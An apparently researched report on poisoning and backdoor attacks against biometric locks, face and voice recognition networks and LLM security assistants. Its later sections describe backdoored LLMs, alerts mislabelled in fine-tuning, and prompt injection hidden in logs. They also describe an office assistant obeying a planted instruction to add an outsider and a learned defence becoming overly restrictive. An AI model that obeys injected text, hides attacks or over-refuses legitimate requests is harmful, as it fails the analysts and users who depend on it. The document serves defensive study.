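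During the attack, the system rejected owners and accepted strangers other than the attacker about as often as before. It still recognised the owner because the owner's ten enrolled pictures stayed in the template. In the 2013 experiment by Biggio and colleagues, by contrast, the system discarded old samples. Lovisotto and colleagues report that it rejected owners more than 90 per cent of the time after ten attack samples.

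The simulation added only the attacker's samples to the template. In practice, the owner's unlocks would limit how far the attacker could shift an averaged template, as honest traffic does in a network detector. They would do little against an attack on the nearest-sample rule, because the attacker's sample would remain in the template.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker designed the glasses on a different network from the one in the lock. Success rates after ten attempts were between 5 and 30 per cent, depending on the two networks and the matching rule. In 85 per cent of pairs, the program didn't produce a design that the lock would accept. The researchers still used the target system to choose which designs to present, so an attacker without access to it would probably do worse.

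The stored template may also be less secret than assumed. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing a protected template using only the system's decisions to accept or reject. The method could help an attacker against an online service that allows many attempts, but it would be hard to use on a phone that asks for a passcode after a few failures.

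Each time the system accepts one of the attacker's samples, it has already let the attacker in wearing the glasses. A thief who wants to get into a phone once therefore needs only evasion. Poisoning is more useful to someone who expects to return often, such as an office visitor who doesn't want to wear strange glasses at the door every time.

### Looking for updates that point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a detector for the attack. Poisoned samples all lie in roughly the same direction from the owner, namely towards the attacker, while honest samples should vary more. For two consecutive updates, the detector calculates the directions $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ between the template's average and the new samples, then compares them:

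$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

A value near 1 means the two samples lie in nearly the same direction. If the value is too high, the system removes the suspicious samples from the template.

However, some honest changes also have a consistent direction. A new beard, for example, shifts every picture of its owner in a similar way. The researchers therefore tested the detector on more than 1.1 million honest updates, in sequences where a person had facial hair, wore glasses, turned their head or was about the same age throughout. The table shows its equal error rate, which is the share of honest pairs of updates it wrongly flags when it is set to miss the same share of poisoned pairs.

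| Type of honest change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

At this setting, the FaceNet system would reject about one in 13 honest pairs of updates. Rejecting an update doesn't lock the owner out immediately, and the system can try to update the template from a later sample. But the errors are most common among people who start wearing glasses, especially sunglasses, whose templates may need to change.

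The detector caught more than 99 per cent of attacks at the attacker's second attempt, when the authentication system still accepted less than 6 per cent of pictures of the attacker's bare face. It's unclear how this fits with the error rates, which imply that the detector misses 5 to 8 per cent of poisoned pairs. Perhaps the first two samples of an attack are easier to recognise than later ones.

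These figures come from the system that compares faces with an average. Lovisotto and colleagues report similar results for other matching rules, but the detector needs two samples, and the nearest-sample rule often lets the attacker in after one. Honest logins could also interfere with detection, because no two poisoned samples are consecutive if the owner's samples enter the template after each one. Comparing each sample with several earlier ones might solve this, but with more false alarms.

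### Face ID and the passcode

Apple's Face ID uses both kinds of update. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may add data from a successful match to its stored data if the quality is good enough. If it rejects a face that was a near match and somebody enters the passcode immediately afterwards, it can also take another capture and add that.

Lovisotto and colleagues compare their update policy to Face ID's, but their system keeps new samples forever and Face ID does not. Apple says Face ID discards data from a successful match after a finite number of further matches. It discards data added when a passcode follows a near match in the same way, or earlier if the user stops matching against it. An attacker's sample would therefore eventually disappear unless the attacker's own unlocks kept adding new ones. Apple doesn't say how many matches pass before Face ID discards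 data or how close a near match must be, so an outsider can't calculate how many steps an attack would need.

An attacker would face other obstacles. According to Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), the phone combines an infrared picture with a depth map made from more than 30,000 projected dots. Coloured frames designed for ordinary photographs probably wouldn't have the same effect on either. Face ID also uses a separate network to detect masks and photos, and it requires the passcode after five failed attempts.

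Soon after the iPhone X went on sale in November 2017, several people reported that relatives could unlock their phones. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) describes a video in which a man unlocked his brother's phone after putting on black-rimmed glasses. The brothers later explained that Face ID had at first rejected the owner's brother, and had started to accept him after he entered the passcode several times following failed attempts. BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* argued that Face ID had worked as Apple intended, since entering the passcode had identified him as the owner.

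Charlie Zervos gave Cult of Mac a similar account. His phone rejected his third cousin until the cousin entered the PIN once, and accepted him from then on. These stories come from the phones' owners, and nobody seems to have tested the phones under controlled conditions, but the stories fit Apple's description of how Face ID learns.

A similar case probably had a different cause. A ten-year-old boy unlocked his mother's new phone on his first attempt. His parents told MacRumors (2017) that nobody had entered the passcode after a failed match. After his mother enrolled her face again, he could no longer unlock the phone. She then repeated the enrolment in the indoor, night-time lighting she had used originally, and he could unlock it again. This suggests an ordinary false match, made more likely by a poor enrolment. Apple had warned that the chance of a false match is different for siblings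 who look alike and for children under 13.

MacRumors concluded that Face ID had never learned the boy's face because nobody had entered the passcode. That doesn't follow, because Face ID can also learn from a successful match. Learning can't have caused the first unlock, but it may have made later ones more reliable.

The attacks that involve a passcode are much weaker than the one with coloured glasses. Anyone who knows the passcode can already unlock the phone, so teaching it a new face adds little. These attacks also work only for people whose faces nearly match the owner's, which rules out most thieves. But if the owner shares the passcode with a lookalike relative and later changes it, the phone might still recognise the relative's face. Resetting Face ID deletes the learned data, but Apple doesn't say whether changing the passcode does.

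### Typing rhythm and other habits

Fingerprint readers can also learn from use. Apple says Touch ID keeps expanding its map of the owner's fingerprint as it finds more overlapping parts.

Continuous authentication checks throughout a session that the same person is still using the device, for example by measuring how long they hold down each key. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) reports that companies already sell such systems for detecting fraud, and that examination services use them to check students' identities. It also warns that accuracy depends entirely on the profile made during training, and that injuries, stress or new habits can change how a person behaves. Operators therefore have the same reason to update these profiles as they have to update face templates.

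Behaviour is harder to recognise than a face, so learning from accepted samples is riskier. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) combined a typed-password check with continuous monitoring of ordinary typing. The equal error rate was 3.77 per cent for the password check and 10.05 per cent for ordinary typing. When set to accept 5 per cent of impostors' samples, the monitor accepted 83.53 per cent of the genuine user's.

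These rates describe impostors who are not trying to change the profile. If a system with the same error rates updated the profile after every accepted sample, about one in 20 samples of an impostor's normal typing would be added to the profile. Each could make the impostor's next sample more likely to pass.

Requiring a password before each update would help less in continuous authentication than it does on a phone. Continuous authentication is meant to catch someone who takes over a session after the owner logs in, and a correct password at login doesn't show who typed the rest. The system could ask for the password again before each update, but that would interrupt the user, which continuous authentication is supposed to avoid.

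## Backdoors in trained face and voice recognition models

A backdoor in the neural network that turns faces into embeddings could put far more accounts at risk than a poisoned template, especially if a supplier sells the same network to many companies.

As before, a lock accepts a picture $x$ if $\|f(x) - c\| \leq t$. Template poisoning moves $c$, one person's template. A backdoor changes the network $f$ so that any face with the trigger gets roughly the same embedding $z$:

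$$f(x + \text{trigger}) \approx z \quad \text{for any face } x$$

The trigger opens an account only if that account's template lies within $t$ of $z$. An attacker can arrange this by choosing a victim whose pictures are in the training data, or by having an accomplice enrol while wearing the trigger. To open every account, $z$ would have to lie within $t$ of every template, which is difficult because developers train these networks to place different people's templates far apart.

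### Sunglasses as a trigger

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and trained a network called DeepID to name the person in each picture. Their attacker knew nothing about the network or the existing pictures but could add new ones with chosen labels, as an employee on the data-collection team might.

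An attacker added 57 pictures of various people to a face recognition network's training data, with the same purple sunglasses pasted onto each face and the victim's name as the label. After training, the network identified about 90 per cent of other faces with these glasses as the victim. It never did so for faces with a different pair, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 98 per cent.

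The 57 pictures were only about 0.01 per cent of the dataset. But if the victim had an average number of pictures, about 470, they made up 11 per cent of the pictures labelled with the victim's name. DeepID's training also used the same number of pictures of each person in every round, so the size of the whole dataset gave the victim little protection.

A fainter version, with the glasses at 20 per cent opacity in the training pictures, also needed only 57 pictures when the glasses were purple. With large black frames, 57 pictures worked 7.25 per cent of the time, but 577 were enough for every design. Another attack used five noisy copies of one photograph and succeeded every time in ten trials. The test pictures were also noisy copies of that photograph, so the result doesn't show that the network would accept the same person in a new picture.

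For the physical test, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. To test each person, they trained the network on 20 photographs of the other four wearing the glasses, plus digitally edited pictures. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned pictures in total, the attack worked from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed from some angles with 200 poisoned pictures. Reading glasses were less effective, but with 80 poisoned pictures the attack worked on at least one photograph of each person.

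DeepID identified faces by choosing from a fixed list of names. Modern biometric locks compare embeddings instead, so an attacker can't simply link the trigger to a new user's name.

### A poisoned badge check

Schorn (2023), of the security company NCC Group, demonstrated poisoning in *Machine Learning 102* on a model that checks a badge photo against a new picture. The model works much like a system that the US Transportation Security Administration was testing at the Detroit and Atlanta airports.

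It is a Siamese network, which processes both pictures in the same way and then decides whether they show the same person. Developers can train such a model on pairs of pictures labelled "same" or "different". An attacker could add pairs showing two different people, one of them with a trigger, and label these pairs "same". The model might then learn to treat the trigger as a match, whoever is on the badge. Schorn's demonstration is a proof of concept on a simplified model and does not show whether anyone could poison the airports' system.

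A master face is a trigger that matches many people without an accomplice. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers got one to work on Siamese networks. In the paper's own tests on networks trained to leave a wide margin between different people, no master face succeeded more than 15.2 per cent of the time.

### Backdoors in complete face recognition systems

Le Roux and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor in one network could defeat a complete system. In each system, one network detects the face and marks points such as the eyes, and an alignment program then rotates and crops the picture. A second network checks that a real person is present, and a third computes the embedding for matching. The researchers combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 systems, and poisoned one network at a time.

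In the main attack, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and an outsider later wears the same trigger to log in as the insider. The survival rate combines the stages:

$$\text{survival} = \text{detected} \times \text{judged live} \times \text{matched}$$

Each factor is a share of the faces, or pairs of faces, that passed the previous stage. The table gives results for one of the 20 systems with digitally added triggers. The detector found at least 94 per cent of the faces in every case.

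| Poisoned network | Trigger | Judged live | Different people matched | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | Small blue square | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector | Stripes over the face | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Stripes over the face | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
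| Embedding network | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding network | Stripes over the face | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| None | Specially designed mask | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

Backdoors can survive detection, alignment and matching, but the liveness check blocks many of these attacks. Poisoning the embedding network with a small patch as the trigger raised the share of different people it wrongly matched from about 3 to 98 per cent. The liveness check rejected four out of five pictures with the patch, even though they showed real people.

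The stripes did better, but the poisoning contributed little to this. An unpoisoned embedding network wrongly matched different people with stripes on their faces 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for a poisoned one. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from pictures of printed or replayed faces and the second from pictures of real ones. Stripes that cover a whole face would also be hard to wear.

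*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a mask with a pattern that makes everyone who wears it look alike to an ordinary, unpoisoned network. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an embedding network to respond to a similar mask, the attack's survival rate was just under 20 per cent, no better than without poisoning.

The poisoned detector learned to mark the eyes and other points as if a face with the trigger were tilted by 30 degrees. The alignment program then rotated the face to correct a tilt that wasn't there, and the unpoisoned embedding network confused the resulting crooked faces with one another.

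A poisoned liveness check could be the most useful to an outsider, who could hold up a photo of an existing user with the trigger on it and wouldn't need an insider's help. Tested separately, the poisoned checks accepted at least 99.9 per cent of printed or replayed faces that carried a trigger. The survival rates don't measure this attack, because they count matches between different people. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes another such backdoor and notes that there has been little research on them.

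The paper lists a false rejection rate of 96 per cent for real faces at the unpoisoned liveness check, which would make the system useless. The figure is probably mislabelled and is more likely the share of real faces that the check accepted.

### A sticky note in front of a camera

*Trembling triggers* points out that researchers had often tested backdoors with the same trigger they used in training, although a camera never records an object in exactly the same way twice. Le Roux and colleagues therefore poisoned an embedding network with pictures of a beige sticky note and photographed ten people with a real one. Survival was about 70 per cent when they compared pictures taken on the same day, but only about 20 per cent for pictures from different days, possibly because the lighting had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to an attack in which the insider enrols on one day and the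 outsider arrives on another. The note also failed if a hand hid two of its sides or somebody drew a large circle on it.

A printed pattern made the detector detect a face where there was none. It survived more than 95 per cent of the time if the insider and the outsider both used it. In effect, the account then stores the pattern instead of a face. For the attack to work, anyone supervising the enrolment would have to miss the sheet of paper.

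### Voices

Speaker verification also compares embeddings, in this case of voices. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) describes an attack on customers whose voices were not in the training data. The researchers grouped the training speakers into clusters and gave each cluster its own trigger sound. An attacker can play the sounds one after another until one produces an embedding close enough to the customer's. The attacker needs no information about the customer, but a service that allows only a few attempts would be harder to attack.

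*MASTERKEY* (2023) reports a larger experiment with a single trigger meant to work against anyone. The researchers poisoned 53 models and attacked 310 unfamiliar speakers with each, for a total of 16,430 combinations of model and victim. They also tested the attack over a direct line, through the air and over the telephone network, and concluded that it was feasible in practice. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) instead links each trigger to a training speaker whose voice resembles a chosen victim's, so the attacker needs to know what the victim sounds like.

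*STEP* (2026) tests a way of detecting such triggers in recordings. Against a clustering attack that used a fixed tone, its equal error rate was 1.2 per cent. At that setting, a bank that received 100,000 genuine calls a day would wrongly flag 1,200 of them. An older detector had an AUC above 98 per cent in the same test but was little better than guessing in the paper's main experiments. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the software normalises each recording, so a bank would have to test any detector on its own system.

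### Ways into the training data

An attacker can rarely change the shared network by logging in. A face lock that learns from its owner usually updates only the owner's template, and the network stays the same until the developer replaces it. To poison the network, an attacker has to gain access to the developer's training data or supply the model.

Developers may collect photographs from the web, where anyone can post them, but an outsider would need to place many poisoned ones. In one test by Le Roux and colleagues, a small-patch backdoor worked almost perfectly when 0.05 per cent of the training pictures carried the patch and a false identity, but failed at 0.01 per cent. In a dataset of five million pictures, those shares would be 2,500 and 500 pictures. The network was trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so at the lower share only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned picture,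 and the network apparently lost the association between the patch and the false identity in the meantime.

It would be easier for an attacker to post correctly labelled pictures of themselves with the patch. But in the system from the table, a clean-label attack of this kind with a small patch made the network match different people only 4.1 per cent of the time.

A dishonest supplier of datasets or outsourced training can choose the labels as well as the data. The attacker in *MASTERKEY* publishes either a poisoned dataset or a finished model and waits for somebody to use it. A downloaded model may also contain a backdoor that didn't come from poisoned data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes tampering directly with a network's weights so that it fails only on specific people.

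*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls attacks through the training data "far from feasible" because outsiders often don't know which system is in use. The paper is promoting its own mask as an alternative, but the objection is reasonable for a stranger trying to get into an office. It applies much less to an employee or a supplier.

### Photographs that people alter themselves

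Members of the public have also tried to poison face recognition to protect their privacy. They target identification systems, which search a database of many people for a match, rather than authentication systems, which check one claimed identity.

*Fawkes* (2020) introduced a program that makes small changes, called cloaks, to photographs before their owner posts them. If a company copies the cloaked photos to build a face search, its model learns a misleading version of the person's face and should fail to recognise them in a new, unaltered photo. The researchers reported 100 per cent protection against models from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but warned that later techniques might defeat the cloaks.

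In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue that this weakness is enough to defeat photo-cloaking tools such as Fawkes. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times, but each cloaked photo has to fool every future model, while a company can keep its copies and wait for a better model. Unlike a spammer, who can change the next message when poisoning stops working, someone who posted a cloaked photo in 2020 can't change the copies others have already made. The same argument applies to LowKey, a similar tool they also tested.

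*Oriole* (2021) found that the cloaks were plainly visible in tests on 54 high-resolution photographs, so people might not want to post the cloaked versions.

### Inspection, retraining and liveness checks

Looking through the training pictures may not reveal a backdoor. Chen and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of pictures that differed most from the average, and none of them were poisoned. Counting pictures per person didn't help either, because the counts already varied widely. Le Roux and colleagues recommend an upper limit on pictures per person, which could still be useful because it would stop an attacker from attaching 2,500 pictures to one identity.

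Human inspectors may also miss triggers that look natural. *FIDA* (2026) uses changes to eyebrow shape or makeup as triggers. It claims that these would work in uncontrolled conditions but concedes that their resemblance to physical features doesn't establish this. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes having several models that process both images and text vote on whether a face carries a trigger, then adding noise to disable it. If the trigger is an ordinary pair of glasses, though, the models have little basis for flagging it.

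Retraining on trusted pictures can remove simple backdoors. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports a test in which it reduced a face backdoor's success rate from 83 to 3 per cent. Fine-pruning, a defence from *Fine-Pruning* (2018), reduced the rate to 11 per cent. It removes the parts of the network that clean pictures rarely activate, then retrains the rest. The researchers think the network was more likely to lose the backdoor because the dataset had only 14 pictures per person. They also designed a modified backdoor to survive such repairs.

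The attack was less reliable when Chen and colleagues started with a network whose first 37 layers had been trained on clean data and trained only the last layer on poisoned pictures. The faint purple sunglasses then needed 1,154 poisoned pictures instead of 57 to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. A pattern of random noise needed only 11, and real glasses worked about as well as before.

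Le Roux and colleagues noticed that networks trained from scratch learn a poisoned identity unusually quickly. Their defence removes the ten identities that the network learns fastest, one every 500 batches, and it stopped the backdoor in all five networks they tried. An attacker who poisoned more than ten identities might get around it. The defence also can't help a customer who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

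A liveness check from a different supplier forces the attacker to get past a network they may not have poisoned. But it only establishes that a real person is present, so somebody wearing ordinary sunglasses could pass it. Supervised enrolment without glasses, stickers or masks would make it much harder for an insider to store the trigger, with little inconvenience to honest users, but it wouldn't protect existing users from a poisoned liveness check.

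## Language models that read security alerts and threat reports

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its tools raise more alerts than its analysts can investigate, and most of the alerts are harmless. SOCs increasingly pass some of the reading to a large language model, usually one they rent or download. As with a face-recognition network, a backdoor in such a model could affect many organisations at once.

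*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design in which a program puts recent logs or alerts into the model's input and asks for a verdict, a summary or a recommended response. Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench are commercial examples. In newer systems the model is an agent, which can run its own searches before it decides. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which agents must fetch their own evidence on 1,247 alerts. Other tools search threat reports, in which security firms describe attackers and their methods. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (Prakash, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns these reports into leads for searching an organisation's own network.

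The best models distinguish real attacks from false alarms fairly well. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified nearly all the false alarms in two sets of alerts, one of 100 and one of 35, and still caught most of the real attacks. These sets are too small to show how often it would miss a rare attack.

### A language model in a malware scanner

Trident, the system by Saul and colleagues that kept its accuracy for a year without retraining, shows where a language model can fit beside older methods. It takes a majority vote of three verdicts on a Windows program:

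1. A conventional classifier examines the file's features.
2. Detection rules examine what the program did in a sandbox. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote these rules from reports on known malware.
3. Gemini reads the sandbox report itself, but only if the classifier and the rules disagree.

In a test of 1,000 reports, Gemini alone caught 96.2 per cent of malware but also flagged 8.8 per cent of harmless programs. The combined system flagged only 0.03 per cent of harmless programs. At those rates, 100,000 harmless files would produce 8,800 false alarms with Gemini alone and 30 with the combined system.

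Gemini wrote some bad rules, so Saul and colleagues kept a rule only if it matched none of the 7,006 harmless programs in their training data. This filter might allow a clean-label attack, which they did not test. A harmless program that shares one behaviour with planned malware would make the filter discard every rule that relies on that behaviour alone. The attacker would have to get the program into the training data before the rules were written, and the classifier would still contribute to the verdict.

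### Three attacks called poisoning

People use the word "poisoning" for three different attacks on systems like these:

| What the attacker plants | What it changes | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False examples in the data for training or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set) | The model | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model |
| False material in a store that the model consults, such as an archive of threat reports or a memory of past cases | Any answer that draws on the material | Until somebody deletes it |
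| Instructions hidden in a log or file, known as prompt injection | The model's response to that text | Only while the text is in the model's input |

Adding false training examples is data poisoning in the strict sense. False material in a store that the model consults leaves the model unchanged but can mislead it repeatedly. Prompt injection is closer to evasion, because the attacker changes only the input, but it can also lead to false material in a store. If an assistant saves a summary of a log that contained hidden instructions, the false summary may become part of its memory.

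### The 250-document experiment

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to compromise a larger model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were generally trained on more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments.

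Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it when the training data contained 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

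This doesn't show that 250 documents could flip a security verdict. A model can output gibberish regardless of the rest of the input, but to flip a verdict it would have to read an alert, write a plausible analysis and reach the wrong conclusion only when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and they didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

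In another experiment, which more closely resembles giving a verdict, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But adding examples to a company's fine-tuning set is much harder for an outsider than posting a web page.

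To use a backdoor, an attacker must get the trigger to the model. This is easier in security work because attackers already write some of the text in the logs the model reads.

### Fine-tuning on mislabelled alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried to flip a security verdict directly. In their scenario, a security operations center (SOC) downloads a fine-tuned model because it scores well on a benchmark, without knowing that the supplier has poisoned it.

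Researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 invented alerts, 150 of them malicious. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them benign. These made up 9 per cent of the enlarged dataset but 40 per cent of its truly malicious alerts.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
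| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | 18.0% | 96% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | 17.3% | 86% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | 0% | 71% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result "a perfect, reliable backdoor", but the poisoned models may simply have called every alert benign. Before fine-tuning, Qwen probably called every alert malicious, which would explain both its 0 per cent and its low accuracy. If so, 17.3 per cent of the test alerts were malicious, and a model that called every alert benign would score exactly 82.7 per cent, as both poisoned models did.

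The paper doesn't report whether the poisoned models also dismissed other users' malicious alerts. If they did, this was an availability attack, and a SOC could discover it by testing the model on a few known attacks.

### False threat reports

An attacker with no access to a model's training data can still publish a false threat report. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. Given the first sentence of a real text, the model wrote the rest. One output described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, as Russian.

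Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, then each judged 28 real and 28 machine-written texts. They believed the fakes in 220 of 280 cases and the real texts in 206 of 280. Ranade and colleagues report the professionals' accuracy as 36.8 per cent, but their counts work out at 47.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The participants believed about three quarters of the texts overall. They were not allowed to use a search engine, with which an analyst at work could have checked where APT41 comes from in a minute.

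Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake text about the SolarWinds hack, a large attack discovered in 2020, to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the connections between them. The software added two false attack methods to the SolarWinds entry, one of which was clicking an icon. A search for campaigns that used this method then returned SolarWinds. The true facts stayed in the graph. The researchers warn that such errors could produce wrong alerts, but they didn't measure the effect on a detector. They also inserted the text themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real collection service would have accepted it.

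A false report can mislead an assistant if the software retrieves it and the model relies on it over other sources. *AuthRank* (2025) tests a defence that scores the credibility of sources. The researchers built a store of about 300 excerpts and used ten poisoned ones against each of five questions. The assistant answered most of them correctly. When asked which country the hacking group Cozy Bear works for, it relied on Wikipedia and ignored the planted articles. Five questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and anyone, including an attacker, can edit Wikipedia.

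A large store also offers some protection, because planted material competes with everything else in it. *MEMSAD* (2026) measured this on general-purpose assistants with 1,000 stored entries. The size of the store made two attacks without a trigger several times less effective. Another attack, which used a specially designed trigger, got its material retrieved every time, but GPT-4o-mini did what the attacker wanted in only 20 per cent of cases, or 48 per cent when it could use tools.

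### Instructions and false evidence in logs

A web server records the addresses visitors request and the user names they try. An attacker can put instructions for the model in these fields without breaking into anything. Pandey and Bhujang tested this on GPT-4o-mini with synthetic logs, using 120 malicious entries in each condition. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded.

| Attack and task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and a keyword filter | Marked fields and a fixed answer format |
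| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct order to ignore earlier instructions, when classifying | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority, when classifying | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure, when summarising | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

The zeros in the top row suggest that the malicious entries were easy to recognise, so the hidden text probably caused the errors in the other rows. When attacks on summaries succeeded without a defence, the model left out the malicious entries or played them down but never explicitly labelled them "benign", so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed these failures. The fixed answer format worked less well than one might expect because the model read the hidden text before choosing an answer.

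GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Real logs are also messier than synthetic ones, which could help or hinder an attacker.

Attackers can also plant false evidence. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that monitor computer systems and repair faults. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) reports that false monitoring data could lead these agents to make harmful repairs, such as replacing a software package with an older, vulnerable version. The attack does not change the model, but the damage to the system remains after the agent has finished reading the data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter based on the structure of the data blocked the attacks without affecting normal performance.

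Decoys, the fake files and accounts that defenders set up to attract intruders, make the problem worse. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an intruder can write anything in some decoys and expect the defender's software to read it.

### Learning from closed tickets

After an investigation, analysts close the ticket as a real attack or a false alarm. They may also correct the assistant's proposed verdict. A company can use these decisions to fine-tune the next model, or store them so the assistant can look up similar cases.

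An outside attacker can't close a SOC's tickets the way a spammer can press "not spam", but they might still influence the analysts who close them. They could set off many harmless alerts that resemble a planned attack, which the analysts would correctly close as false alarms. They could also use prompt injection to produce a misleading summary that leads a hurried analyst to close a real attack as a false alarm, creating a lasting wrong label.

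No published study seems to have tested either method on a SOC's tickets. Karlsen and Eilertsen's mislabelled alerts resemble wrongly closed tickets, but the researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves. The closest tests involve defences that learn from incidents.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a system called SED, which writes a new security rule after each attack it recognises. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in material that an AI office assistant would read. The assistant obeyed, and SED correctly judged this harmful, but the rule SED wrote was often so broad that it also blocked legitimate requests to add people. Before the attack, the assistant completed all 50 legitimate requests across ten runs. After a single poisoned incident, it completed 18 (36 per cent). In a second batch of ten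 runs, it completed 52 per cent.

SED still blocked the original attack every time, and five attempts to corrupt it in other ways failed. The attack also works only if the assistant obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had no incident to learn from.

As a defence, Noor and Jiang checked each new rule's wording and tested it on made-up legitimate requests. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 needed no change, nine could be narrowed and one remained too broad. Even without an attacker, SED wrote restrictive rules when it misclassified legitimate behaviour as harmful.

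*Membrane* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a defence that stores harmful and harmless requests. When an attacker controlled the feedback and supplied 20 per cent poison, the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent.

In both studies, poisoning mainly made the defence too strict. A SOC's tickets could have the opposite effect because most of them record false alarms. An assistant that generalised too broadly from these tickets would be more likely to dismiss real attacks.

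## How often poisoning is found in practice

Public records contain little evidence that attackers poison security detectors. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 68 case studies. Only one, the case of the ransomware mutants on VirusTotal, describes a real incident in which somebody may have poisoned a detector's training data, and the evidence for it is weak.

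### Counting the cases in ATLAS

MITRE classifies each case study as an incident or an exercise, which is usually a demonstration by researchers. Suppose a case counts as data poisoning if its title or summary describes somebody changing the data a model learns from, or showing how to do it. Suppose it concerns a detector if the main target is a system that looks for malware, spam, phishing or malicious traffic, screens payments for fraud, recognises faces or checks people's identities. The catalogue then breaks down like this:

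| | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All case studies | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| The target is a detector | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Data poisoning of a detector | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the 14 detector cases involves a payment-fraud screen.

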